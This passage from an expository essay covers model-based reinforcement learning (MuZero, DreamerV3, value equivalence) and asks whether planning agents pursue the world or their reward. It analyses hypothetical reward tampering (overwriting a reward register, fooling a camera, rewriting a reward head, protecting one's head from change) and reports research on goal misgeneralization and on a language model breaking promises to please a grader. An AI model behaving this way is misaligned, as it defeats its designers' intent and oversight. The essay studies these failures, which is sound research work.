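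Value equivalence is defined relative to the two sets, so a model can be value equivalent for one pair and not for another. In the example, let $\Pi$ contain "always wait" and "always push", and let $\mathcal V$ contain functions that depend only on the door. If $v$ is 10 for an open door and 0 for a closed one, pushing at a closed door gives $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ in both the two-state model and the real environment, regardless of the wall's colour. Strictly, the definition compares models over the same states, so the two-state model represents every four-state model that predicts the door correctly, whatever it predicts about the wall.

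### Why the set of acceptable models shrinks

Each pairing of a policy in $\Pi$ with a function in $\mathcal V$ adds one equation per state, and an acceptable model must satisfy all of them, so enlarging $\Pi$ or $\mathcal V$ can only rule models out. Suppose we add to $\mathcal V$ a function that is 1 when the wall is red and 0 when it is blue. An acceptable model must then predict the wall's colour one step ahead, which the two-state model cannot do.

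With enough functions and policies, the equations determine the whole environment. A function that is 0 everywhere reduces the operator to the expected reward, so it determines the reward function. A function that is 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere determines the probability of moving to that state. The zero function, one such function for each state, and one policy for each action are enough. Grimm and colleagues prove that when all policies and functions are included, the only acceptable model is the true one, so if the network can't represent it, no acceptable model exists.

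They also bound how quickly this happens when the rewards are known. For $m$ policies and $k$ functions, none of them redundant, the acceptable transition rules form a set whose dimension is at most

$$|\mathcal S|\left(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A| - mk\right)$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The robot has four states and three actions, counting the key card. Its transition table has 12 rows of four probabilities, and each row sums to 1, which leaves 36 free numbers. With two policies and two functions the bound is 32. With three policies and four functions it is 0. The numbers $m$ and $k$ multiply because each function gives a separate equation under each policy. A function that is a weighted sum of others already in $\mathcal V$ changes nothing, since a model that is right about the others is automatically right about it.

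The practical argument for value equivalence is that networks have limited capacity. Grimm and colleagues show that, among the models a network can represent, the one that best predicts the next state may not be value equivalent, even when another one is. A network that can make only one binary distinction, and is trained to predict the next scene, might well use that distinction to represent the wall.

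### Proper value equivalence

In practice somebody has to choose the functions in $\mathcal V$. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed this choice by applying the Bellman operator repeatedly. Applying it $k$ times looks $k$ steps ahead and multiplies the influence of the starting function by $\gamma^k$. In the limit that influence vanishes, and what remains is the policy's value function. A model is proper value equivalent with respect to $\Pi$ if

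$$\tilde V_\pi = V_\pi \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi$$

Many different models can meet this condition even when $\Pi$ contains every policy. Grimm and colleagues prove that any of them is good enough for planning, because a policy that is best in the model is also best in the environment. This holds as long as $\Pi$ contains all the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. They also consider features that don't affect the value of any policy in $\Pi$, such as the background of an image. The model can give such a feature any behaviour and still meet the condition.

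The condition even leaves some freedom in the rewards. Suppose a robot that steps onto a ramp rolls down to the dock in two steps, with no choices on the way, and receives a reward of 1 on the second step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the top of the ramp is worth 0.9. A model that predicts a reward of 0.9 on the first step and then ends the episode gives the top the same value, even though the real robot receives nothing on that step. In Atari, MuZero's training penalises this mismatch, because the loss compares predicted reward with the reward signal at every step. Grimm and colleagues argue that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's loss also reduces an error measure for proper value equivalence. A change to MuZero they derived from this connection gave a small but significant improvement in Atari.

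### The key card

When the robot tries the key card on a closed door, the door always opens if the wall beside it is red and never opens if the wall is blue. The reward still depends only on the door.

| Policy at a closed door | Real value, red wall | Real value, blue wall | Two-state model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always push | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Always use the card | 9 | 0 | The same number for both walls |

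Any number the two-state model gives for the card is wrong by at least 4.5 for one of the walls. The best policy uses the card beside a red wall and pushes beside a blue one. The robot can't carry out this policy, because its policy network receives the same latent state in both cases. Grimm and colleagues describe this failure in general terms. If $\Pi$ omits even one deterministic policy, and that policy is the only optimal one, planning in the model can return a worse policy.

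A policy of pushing only beside red walls would also make the colour matter. But a robot that merges the colours can't follow that policy either, so its model never has to evaluate it. The key card is a more serious case because the robot could start always using the card at any time, without any information about the wall.

For MuZero, $\Pi$ is in effect the collection of policies it has followed so far, because training unrolls the model only along actions the agent took. Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021) point out in *Self-Consistent Models and Values* that each latent state corrected by this training corresponds to a real situation the agent reached through those actions. They add that if a model only has to predict the current policy's value correctly, its transitions may have to change whenever the policy does, while its reward predictions may stay the same. But the search also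 considers actions the agent hasn't tried. If exploration leads the robot to use the card a few times, the losses for red and blue walls begin to differ, and training pushes the encoder to separate them. If the robot never tries the card, nothing in MuZero's loss trains the encoder to separate them.

### States that must support a picture

DreamerV3 is trained to reconstruct the image from its latent state, which encourages its encoder to keep the colour of the wall from the start. When the robot discovers the key card, the latent state probably already contains the distinction the robot needs.

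Reconstruction also mattered most for performance in the experiment described earlier, in which Hafner and colleagues blocked one or the other of DreamerV3's training signals. Training adjusts a network by passing corrections, called gradients, back through the layers that produced a prediction. When the researchers kept the reward and value gradients from reaching the latent state, the reward head still learned to predict reward from the state but no longer affected what the state contained. Letting those gradients through helped on only some of the 14 tasks. Hafner and colleagues published these results as learning curves without a table of scores, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

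A reward head can thus work well on a latent state learned with little regard to reward, though in DreamerV3 this means the head also receives a great deal of information irrelevant to reward. Hafner and colleagues suggested that later agents could learn their states from data without reward information, and Dreamer 4 did this in the first phase of its training on video.

Training a state to reconstruct images can still lose details that matter. A wall fills much of an image and an indicator light only a few pixels, so getting the light wrong adds little to the decoder's error. The loss that makes DreamerV3's codes easier to predict can also remove detail. Hafner and colleagues explain that games in which single pixels matter need a weak version of this loss, while complex scenes need a strong one. Earlier world models needed a different setting for each. DreamerV3 uses the same small weight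 for both and switches the loss off once the codes are predictable enough.

### Predicting embeddings in place of pixels

Several agents from 2026 drop the decoder and train the latent state to predict an embedding, the vector that the network computes from a single image. In *Dreamer-CDP*, the memory learns to predict the embedding of the next image. Its designers tested it in Crafter, a simpler relative of Minecraft, where each agent played for one million steps and was scored with extra weight on rare achievements.

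| Agent | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3, with image reconstruction | 14.5% |
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2% |
| Dreamer-CDP, no reward gradients into the latent state | 12.7% |
| Dreamer-CDP, no embedding prediction | 3.2% |

The difference between the top two rows could be due to chance, and Dreamer-CDP collected less total reward than DreamerV3 (9.8 against 11.7). The drop to 3.2% is much larger than the uncertainty. The version that scored 3.2% still learned from rewards and the ends of episodes, so these signals alone produced a poor latent state in a game where rewards are rare.

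The same tests included MuDreamer, an older variant inspired by MuZero, which replaces reconstruction with predictions of value and of the action the agent took. It scored 7.3% in Crafter. It had performed about as well as Dreamer on Atari games and simulated control tasks, and better when the scenes had naturalistic backgrounds. This is roughly what the wall example suggests. Training a latent state on value helps when most of the image is irrelevant, but hurts when value provides little to learn from.

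*R2-Dreamer* (2026) also removes the decoder, and uses a linear layer to map the latent state to the embedding of the current image. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) introduces NE-Dreamer, which instead predicts the next image's embedding from the history. On four tasks in which an agent explores 3D rooms and must remember what it has seen, NE-Dreamer did substantially better than both DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer, with equal model sizes, 50 million steps and five runs per task. Changing its target from the next embedding to the current one removed almost all of the gain. On 20 ordinary control tasks, NE-Dreamer performed about as well as DreamerV3.

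Bredis and colleagues then froze the trained agents and fitted a new decoder to each one's latent states, solely to inspect what the states contained. In the images decoded from DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer, the object that mattered for the task sometimes disappeared shortly after appearing, although the scene had not changed. It stayed in the images decoded from NE-Dreamer. The published evidence is only a handful of image sequences, but if the object is really missing from the latent state, the reward head can't predict the reward for reaching it.

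Predicting embeddings removes the bias towards things that cover many pixels. But the network that computes the embedding is itself learned, so it may omit the indicator light too.

### MuZero's latent space on a small problem

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, trained MuZero on problems small enough to inspect completely. In MountainCar, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to reach the top. Two numbers, position and speed, describe its whole situation. The researchers gave MuZero a latent state of four numbers, encoded situations from across the whole range of positions and speeds, and plotted the results in three dimensions.

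Before training, nearly all situations had almost the same latent state. By the end, the latent states had spread into a curved sheet from which one could largely recover position and speed, although some regions were stretched and others compressed. Situations with similar values had latent states that were close together. A car about to reach the top and one that has just missed its chance may differ only slightly in position and speed, but their latent states were far apart because it takes many steps to get from one situation to the other.

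The experiment shows that MuZero keeps what matters for value. In MountainCar, position and speed both affect how soon the car can reach the top, so a model needs both to get the values right. The result therefore doesn't show that MuZero discovers the structure of the world from reward alone. The experiment also couldn't have shown whether MuZero discards what doesn't matter for value, because MountainCar contains nothing like the wall.

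De Vries and colleagues also traced one successful drive in two ways, by encoding the real situation at every step and by encoding only the first situation and rolling the dynamics function forward with the same actions. The two paths should describe the same drive, but they separated, and the rolled-out path occupied a different region of the latent space. They saw this repeatedly. MuZero's loss doesn't prevent it because the loss compares only predictions, not latent states.

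"Visualizing MuZero Models" tested two extra penalties meant to keep the path of states that MuZero rolls out in its model close to the path of encoded real situations. One penalised the distance between a rolled-out state and the encoding of the real situation. The other required a decoder to recover the real situation from the rolled-out state. In MountainCar, both versions learned faster than ordinary MuZero and reached the same final performance. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole and gets frequent rewards, neither penalty helped.

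Despite the drift, all the agents still solved MountainCar in a further test when they saw the real situation only once every ten steps and relied on the model in between. One version with the distance penalty solved it with gaps of up to 200 steps, the length of a whole episode, though this part of the study used a single run. Rolled-out states can evidently lie away from the encoded states they should match and still lead to good actions, because the networks that take them as input have learned to use both regions.

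### Decoding MuZero in five games

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined larger problems by training a MuZero agent on each of five games, together with a decoder trained to redraw the board or screen from the latent state. For the Atari games, they gave the decoder's loss a weight of 25 and penalised differences between rolled-out and encoded states. They compared each agent with one trained without a decoder.

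| Game | Result with decoder | Result without | Decoded from familiar situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, 9×9 board | 1089 Elo | 1000 Elo | Stones accurate |
| Gomoku | 1049 Elo | 1000 Elo | Stones mostly accurate, some blurred extras |
| Breakout | 359 points | 383 points | Ball missing |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,529 points | 3,733 points | Moving figures blurred |
| Pong | 19.7 points | 20.1 points | Ball blurred |

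Elo is a rating of playing strength, and a lead of 89 points means winning about five games in eight. The decoder did not consistently harm play.

Although the ball is missing from the decoded pictures of Breakout, the latent state very probably held information about it. Random play scores about 2 points, and an agent can hardly score 359 without information about where the ball is. The decoder perhaps failed to draw the ball because it covers so few pixels. A blank in a decoded picture is therefore weak evidence that the agent lacks something. The decoder's loss also helped to shape the latent state here, so it may have added details that the decoded pictures do show.

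Guei and colleagues partly addressed the second problem by varying the decoder's weight in Breakout. The decoded pictures were mostly wrong with weights of 15 or less and much better with weights of 25 or more, but the scores ranged from 331 to 384 with no clear trend. Visual detail apparently made little difference to how well MuZero played, as we would expect from the theory of value equivalence.

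The researchers also decoded rolled-out states into images. In Go and Gomoku the images were good for the first few steps and blurred by step 20, but even rollouts from the start of the game followed the real course of play fairly well. In the Atari games the rollouts stayed close to the real game for only about five steps, the depth at which MuZero trains. Errors were generally larger in 500 games from early in training, whose positions had become unfamiliar to the network, than in 500 recent games. The researchers cite earlier work by He, Moerland and Oliehoek, who found MuZero's evaluations unreliable in unfamiliar states.

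In Gomoku, MuZero's latent state can lose much of the board but still retain the result of the game. The search sometimes continues after a player has won, and the decoded boards for these impossible positions are blurred. In one of them, White completes a row of five after Black has won, and the value estimate still favours Black. On average, value estimates stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game.

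Deeper searches use more of these rolled-out states. Raising the search above 400 simulations per move improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations.

### What a reward head can respond to

The limit on a reward head follows from the way the agent computes its predictions. If the encoder gives two histories the same latent state, then for any sequence of actions the agent makes the same predictions about both:

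$$e(h) = e(h') \;\Rightarrow\; \rho(e(h), a) = \rho(e(h'), a) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

The same holds for every later step of a rollout and for the value estimate at its end. No reward head, however well trained, can make the two-state robot prefer a red wall to a blue one. Nor can a reward head respond to a difference that never appears in the observations, such as whether the dock supplies any current. A head could in principle separate two latent states that are very close but not identical, but it would need strong evidence from training.

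We can expect an agent trained like MuZero to keep the differences that changed reward, value or the search's choices in the games it has played. It may also keep others. Value equivalence permits a model to discard the colour of the wall, but MuZero's loss doesn't require this, so the colour may remain in the latent state by accident. An agent trained like Dreamer keeps most of what is conspicuous, whether or not it affects reward, so its reward head can respond to more, including the wrong things. If the door happened to be open on every day that the wall was blue, a head that used the colour would have predicted reward as well as one that used the door. The two-state model could not have made this mistake because it doesn't represent the colour.

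A reward head can also respond to differences that don't exist in the world. The drifting paths in MountainCar gave a single real situation two latent states, one encoded and one rolled out, and a head may output a different number for each. MuZero's five-step unroll trains the head on both kinds of state, and DreamerV3's losses penalize differences between the two, but neither guarantees agreement far into a rollout.

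Further training can restore a lost distinction if some loss depends on it. The corridor robot's encoder maps the photograph of the dock and the real dock to the same latent state. Once the robot has driven up to the photograph and received no reward, the reward loss pushes the encoder to separate them. Training a decoder to reconstruct the photograph's edges might separate them before the robot makes the trip. Dreamer 4's world model doesn't change during imagination training, so a distinction that is missing at that point stays missing. If the merged situations are a working off switch and a broken one, the agent's plans can't depend on which it has.

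## Three things such an agent might value, and how to tell them apart

The encoder limits which situations an agent can distinguish, but the agent might still pursue many different things. Suppose a robot's job is to keep a lamp working. A program checks the robot's camera image and stores the robot's reward in a memory register, writing 1 if the image shows a lit lamp and 0 otherwise. The robot plans using predicted reward, as MuZero does in Atari.

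The robot might value a feature of the world, such as the lamp being lit. It might instead value an artefact of its own representation, meaning a group of latent states that the reward head scores highly by mistake. Or it might value reward itself, either the reward signal in the register or the reward that the head predicts. The robot could raise one of these two numbers without raising the other.

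An agent can also value several of these things at once. The essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* distinguishes an agent that wants more reward, other things equal, from one that wants nothing else. A robot of the first kind might overwrite its register when this is easy and still spend most of its day on lamps.

### Five things to do about a broken lamp

Suppose the lamp breaks. The robot can do one of five things, each of which takes one step. It can repair the lamp, hold a photograph of a lit lamp in front of its camera, overwrite the register with a 10, go to a corner of the room for which the reward head wrongly predicts 3, or rewrite its reward head to output 100 for every latent state.

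| Act | Lamp afterwards | Reward received | Present head's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the lamp | Lit | 1 | 1 |
| Hold up the photograph | Dark | 1 | Training leaves it open |
| Overwrite the register | Dark | 10 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | Dark | 0 | 3 |
| Rewrite the reward head | Dark | 0 | 0 |

The present head is the head the robot has when it chooses. We assume it predicts 0 for overwriting the register because the robot has never done this and expects its camera to keep showing a dark lamp. If the robot had once overwritten the register by accident, the head might have learned to predict 10.

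For a robot that knows what each act does, the candidates imply different choices.

| What the robot values | What it does |
|---|---|
| The lamp being lit | Repairs the lamp |
| A camera image of a lit lamp | Repairs the lamp or holds up the photograph, whichever is easier |
| The number in the register | Overwrites the register |
| Latent states that the present head scores highly by mistake | Goes to the corner |
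| A high output from whatever head it has | Rewrites the head |

The camera image gets its own row because it is also a feature of the world, though not the one the designer had in mind, and it may be unclear which of the two a latent variable refers to. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise separate interfering with a reward function from interfering with its input, such as by putting the photograph in front of the camera. They point out that the camera still works normally in that case. The photograph breaks the link between the camera's image and the thing that matters for the task.

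The robot's preference for the corner depends on a quirk of the latent state, so choosing the corner is a small case of model exploitation. If someone moves a box and the corner's latent state shifts slightly, the robot may no longer prefer the corner, although it is the same place as before. One could also say that the robot values a feature of the world, being in that corner, but this description leaves out the preference's dependence on the latent state.

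### Ranking by a number without wanting the number

The robot compares futures by the output of its reward head, so it is tempting to conclude that it wants this output to be high. In that case it should rewrite the head. To see why it need not, let $z_a$ be the latent state that the robot predicts after act $a$, let $\rho$ be the present head, and let $\rho_a$ be the head it would have after that act. There are two ways to choose:

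$$\text{by the present head:}\ \arg\max_a \rho(z_a) \qquad\qquad \text{by the later head:}\ \arg\max_a \rho_a(z_a)$$

The two heads are the same for every act except rewriting, so they give the same scores. For rewriting, the present head gives 0, because the lamp stays dark, while the later head gives 100. A robot that chooses by the present head uses $\rho$ as its criterion, the rule by which it ranks futures, and does not aim at a high output from $\rho$. MuZero works like this during a search, because it uses the same network weights at every node of the tree.

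A robot that chooses by the present head will still go to the corner, where the prediction is 3. This doesn't show that it wants high predictions, because the same robot passes up a prediction of 100.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan et al., 2016) proves results of this kind for idealised agents. In its example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it set its own utility function to return 1 whatever happens. If the agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then, the change is optimal, because every later moment gets the highest possible score. If the agent scores the future by its present function and foresees how the change would affect its later moves, it leaves the function alone, because after the change it would win fewer games.

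The proof needs the condition about foresight. Suppose the repair takes two steps, and the robot can rewrite its head during the first step without penalty. After the rewrite, every act scores 100, so the robot has no reason to finish the repair and finishes it, say, half the time. Without discounting, a robot that foresees this scores rewriting at 0.5 and leaving the head alone at 1. A robot that assumes it will carry on as before scores both at 1, so it might still rewrite its head. The theorem also doesn't cover changes to what the agent perceives, so it doesn't show that the robot would put down the photograph.

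Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction about people and pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* recounts Bishop Joseph Butler's 1726 argument against the view that people ultimately want only their own pleasure. We enjoy eating food but would not enjoy swallowing a stone, which suggests that we have an appetite for food itself and that the pleasure comes from satisfying it. Garson's *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (2016) separates what a desire is about from the mechanism that sustains it. A parent's concern for a child might persist only because it is associated with pleasure, but still be about the child. Similarly, reward may have shaped every output of the robot's head without the robot's plans being about reward.

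Garson adds that a desire can last for life without being fulfilled, if the person enjoys imagining its fulfilment. Similarly, a policy that never reaches the real corner could keep practising the trip in imagination, because the reward head still predicts a reward of 3.

But as Sober (1992) replied, Butler's argument is about what people want, while the view it attacks is about why they want it. A person may have a real appetite for food, but only for the sake of pleasure. Likewise, the robot might seek a lit lamp only to get a 1 in the register. The difference between criterion and object shows that an agent can rank futures by predicted reward without wanting the prediction to be high, but it doesn't show what a particular agent wants.

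### Why training leaves the photograph open

Let $x$ be 1 if the camera image shows a lit lamp and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be 1 if the robot has put a photograph in front of the camera. Suppose the training data contain only real lamps, so $p$ is always 0. Now consider a family of reward heads, one for each number $w$:

$$\rho_w(x,p) = x\,(1 - w\,p)$$

On the training data, every one of these heads outputs $x$, the correct reward, so they all have zero error. For the photograph they output $1-w$. The head with $w=0$ predicts 1 and treats the photograph as a lamp, the head with $w=1$ predicts 0, and the head with $w=-2$ predicts 3. Because they all fit the data equally well, which one the robot ends up with depends on the network's design, its starting weights and the kinds of pattern it learns most easily.

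As with the photograph of the dock, an encoder that reads only the current image can't distinguish a good enough photograph from a lamp. An encoder that reads the history has a record of the robot picking up the photograph and raising its arm before the image changed from dark to lit, so it can give two identical images different latent states.

Keeping this difference helps a model predict future observations, because the camera will show a dark lamp again when the robot lowers its arm. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about a simulated agent that collects diamonds and can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The agent can later clear its view, so a good predictive model should keep track of where the real diamonds are. They suggest computing reward from the state of such a model, but warn that the reward function may misinterpret that state. In the formula,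 storing information about the photograph makes $p$ available to the head but does not determine $w$.

Adding photographs to the training data would settle $w$, but in the wrong direction. The camera program records a 1 when the photograph is in front of the camera, so the reward head would be trained to predict 1. It would then predict the recorded reward more accurately but be further from what the designer intended. To push $w$ towards 1, the designer needs a different source of reward, such as a person who looks at the lamp and records a 0.

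The robot must also meet such cases often enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for average reward can leave an agent with the wrong goal if situations that separate it from the right one are rare enough. If one episode in a thousand offers a photograph, a robot that always uses it loses at most 0.001 in average reward. The paper proposes training the agent to minimize its regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, in the situation where that regret is largest. Using the photograph then counts as a regret of 1, however rarely one appears.

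### What the agent pursues when things come apart

Putting a box on the corridor's pressure plate would separate the dock from the reward signal, which went together in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) reports a similar test on agents that had no learned model of the world. In the video game CoinRun, the agents were rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much less likely to ignore it.

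The method can separate only the possibilities that the experimenter thinks to test. In another game, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of trials, so colour mattered more to it than shape. In CoinRun, an agent that runs to the end of the level could be moving right or seeking the wall there. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic used to train the policy gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so someone who had inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour. The same kind of mismatch between critic and policy could arise in Dreamer.

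An experimenter can also change an agent's beliefs without changing its surroundings. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents that described opposite preferences of the grader, the automated process that scores the model's answers. In one task, the model had to either break a promise or leave its work unfinished. A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finished work and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

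The researchers treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary by task type. Their measure doesn't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else.

Beliefs matter for the lamp robot too. If it doesn't know that overwriting the register gives 10, it will repair the lamp even if it values only the number in the register. A fair test would first teach it what the register does. But if we teach it by having it overwrite the register and receive the reward, we also train its reward head to predict 10, which changes the robot we wanted to test.

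### What the planning computation takes as input

Reading the program also shows what the choice depends on. The lamp robot's search doesn't read the register. Like the pressure plate in the corridor, the register affects the search only through earlier training and any past rewards in the history. The program does use the head's weights, but the robot chooses its next act before that act can change them.

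Everitt and colleagues turn this kind of inspection into a rule. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to its goal only if a causal path runs from its action, through that thing, to the quantity it maximises. If a robot scores futures with its present head, a later head can't change those scores directly, but it can change the robot's later actions. A robot that accounts for this when planning may therefore have a reason to protect its head from being changed. The rule can only exclude motives, because a causal path can exist without having any effect.

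The lamp, the photograph and the corner all reach the comparison as numbers from the same head, so we also can't tell from the program's structure which of them the head scores highest.

### What the latent state represents

The lamp robot can't aim for a high number in the register if nothing in its latent state varies with that number, just as the two-state robot couldn't prefer a red wall to a blue one.

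*Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) proposes a way to measure such differences. The model predicts the latent states that two sequences of actions would lead to from the same history, and the researchers measure the distance between them. A simulator supplies the true outcomes. The score is the probability that two futures with different outcomes lie further apart than two with the same outcome, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

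For the robot, the outcome would be whether the lamp is lit, and the pairs would include repairing the lamp and holding up the photograph. A score near 0.5 would suggest that the model largely fails to distinguish lit from unlit outcomes, although the reward head might still be able to use a small difference in the right direction. A score of 1 would show that the latent state distinguishes them, but not that the reward head uses the difference. The robot might represent the photograph accurately and still predict a reward of 1 for it.

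### Only behaviour?

A sceptic might object that the robot only multiplies numbers and picks the action with the highest total, so it has behaviour but no values. For some machines, this is the better description. A robot that replays one memorised sequence of movements may repair the lamp every day, but if someone moves the lamp a metre to the left, the robot will repeat the same movements where the lamp used to be.

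Langosco and colleagues tested a way to make this distinction precise. Their method compares the explanation that an agent was pursuing some goal with the explanation that it was following an arbitrary rule, based on the path it took. In a small grid, an agent that kept going to the goal's old position after the goal had moved had a probability of over 99.9% of being goal-directed, even though it had the wrong goal. The probability was about 7% for an agent that had memorised one path and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each, and it quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

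Talking about an agent's values is useful for predicting what it will do. The essay *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that systems with nearly identical behaviour in training can act very differently afterwards, depending on what motivated them. We couldn't predict from a list of past repairs which of the robots in the table will leave the lamp dark once it has the choice.

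*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* goes further and treats desires as working parts of an agent rather than a convenient way to describe what it does. This fits a planning robot fairly well, since swapping its reward head immediately changes its choices. DreamerV3's trained policy acts without the reward head, so the description fits it less well, and claims about what DreamerV3 values depend more on what it does when the coin, the lamp or the reward turns up somewhere new.

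## Whether search makes predicted reward the goal

A planning robot acts differently as soon as someone swaps its reward head, which suggests that predicted reward is its goal. Much of the debate about this starts from *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), in which the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a network during training without becoming what the trained network seeks. Turner added in a 2023 note that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely after it has led to reward. MuZero and Dreamer both learn a model, so the argument may not apply to them.

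### What reward does during training

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. The lamp robot would be one if it overwrote its register and left the lamp dark.

Suppose a person trains another robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that produced the behaviour, such as recognising rubbish and steering towards it. Later the robot learns what the button does. Turner argues that it still has no reason to press the button, because the plans that training strengthened were about rubbish. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would strengthen button-pressing, and a robot that spends its time pressing the button puts less rubbish in bins. But Turner allows that an agent may come to value reward weakly, or strongly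 if thoughts about reward were already guiding its actions when the reward arrived.

One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, robots that seek reward, the goal or red objects all do equally well. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes without making that their main aim.

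A more technical objection relies on proofs that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest possible reward. Value iteration, for example, repeatedly updates the value of every state from the values of its neighbours, so a huge reward in a distant state eventually affects what the agent does in its current one. Turner replies that real agents don't meet the conditions of these proofs. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so a sensible one never discovers every source of reward.

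This reply is less convincing for a planner, which can find a route to a reward it has never collected if its model predicts that reward. Turner's essay makes an exception for one planner, AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run. AIXI weighs every computable theory of its surroundings and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Turner accepted that AIXI maximises reward but thought this had no practical relevance, because no real system that learns by reinforcement converges to AIXI.

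### Turner and Gwern on AlphaZero

The writer Gwern thinks the exception is much larger. In a discussion under the essay *Non-myopia stories*, Gwern argued that AlphaZero uses the rules of Go to plan ahead to finished games, which a fixed function scores as won or lost, and that the program optimises this score. Turner agreed that a system optimises reward if most of the optimisation comes from explicit search on an explicit reward criterion, but denied that AlphaZero meets this condition.

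The dispute continued in the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, an essay Turner published in March 2024. There Turner called a model-based agent "reward-driven" if it is effective and most of its optimisation comes from search rather than from evaluating the leaves, the positions where the search stops. AlphaZero gets its leaf scores mostly from a network, and Turner pointed out that it was still extremely good without search.

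Gwern replied that the leaf scores matter less as the search grows. With enough search, every line of play reaches the end of the game, where the rules determine the true result and errors in the network's estimates no longer matter. On this view the network is only a cache, a store of answers that saves the search from working them out again, and adding a cache to a function does not change what it computes. Gwern also cited the way such programs give up pieces or territory to make victory safer when ahead and take big risks when behind, which they do because their search receives only wins and losses, not the margin.

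This is good evidence against the idea that the programs aim at capturing pieces. But it can't distinguish pursuing winning from pursuing reward, because the program was rewarded for winning. Turner had listed winning among the things AlphaZero might pursue instead of the reward signal. To apply Turner's definition, we would need a situation in which the program could get the reward without winning, which Go doesn't provide. Gwern and Turner disagree partly about what "reward" means. Gwern uses the word to include the result that the reward function scores, while Turner means the signal itself, and a program can rank futures by a number without having that number as its goal. The rest of their disagreement is empirical, about how much of the choice comes from search.

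### More search in a learned model

Gwern's argument needs two premises: that a long enough search finds the best plan in its tree, and that the tree is the real game's. Both are true of AlphaZero. The first roughly holds for MuZero too, because, as Schrittwieser and colleagues note, the kind of search it uses converges on the optimal policy in single-agent problems and on perfect play in two-player games. But MuZero builds its tree with a learned dynamics function, so the second premise fails. Write $Q^*$ for the true action values and $\hat Q^*$ for the best values obtainable inside the learned model. Then with unlimited search the two programs choose

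$$\text{AlphaZero:}\ \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a) \qquad\qquad \text{MuZero:}\ \arg\max_a \hat Q^*(z,a)$$

Searching longer can raise the lamp robot's predicted reward while lowering its real reward. Its reward head wrongly predicts a reward of 3 for the corner of the room and correctly predicts 1 for repairing the lamp. If the corner is several steps away, a short search may not reach it, and the robot repairs the lamp. A longer search finds the corner, so the robot goes there and receives nothing.

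MuZero's searches are also too short for the value estimates at their leaves to become negligible. In Atari, 50 simulations add 50 nodes to the tree, so no leaf can be more than 50 steps deep. With a discount factor of 0.997, a value estimate at that depth still has a weight of $0.997^{50}$, or about 86%. The weight would take about 230 steps to fall to half. This is far from a search in which every leaf gives the true result, but the weights alone don't show whether the predicted rewards or the leaf estimates decide the choice, since two actions may lead to nearly equal leaf estimates and differ only in their early predicted rewards.

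In board games, MuZero's search relies on its value estimate even when it reaches a finished game, whereas AlphaZero's search takes the result from the rules. Because MuZero uses no predicted rewards and no discounting in these games, the score of each line of play is a single network output, however deep the search goes.

Gwern also argues that training eventually corrects the network's errors, because the system's estimates derive from real reward. Playing new games does correct MuZero's predictions, but only about things it tries. If the robot never goes to the corner, nothing lowers its prediction of 3. Turner's point about exploration therefore applies while an agent is learning its model, though not when it plans with that model.

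Another participant in the *Non-myopia stories* discussion doubted that value estimates are accurate enough even in Go, citing published attacks on the Go program KataGo. Gwern answered that model-free agents tend to be even more vulnerable. That comparison may be correct, but it does not show that planners' value estimates are accurate.

### Thinking time in Go and Atari

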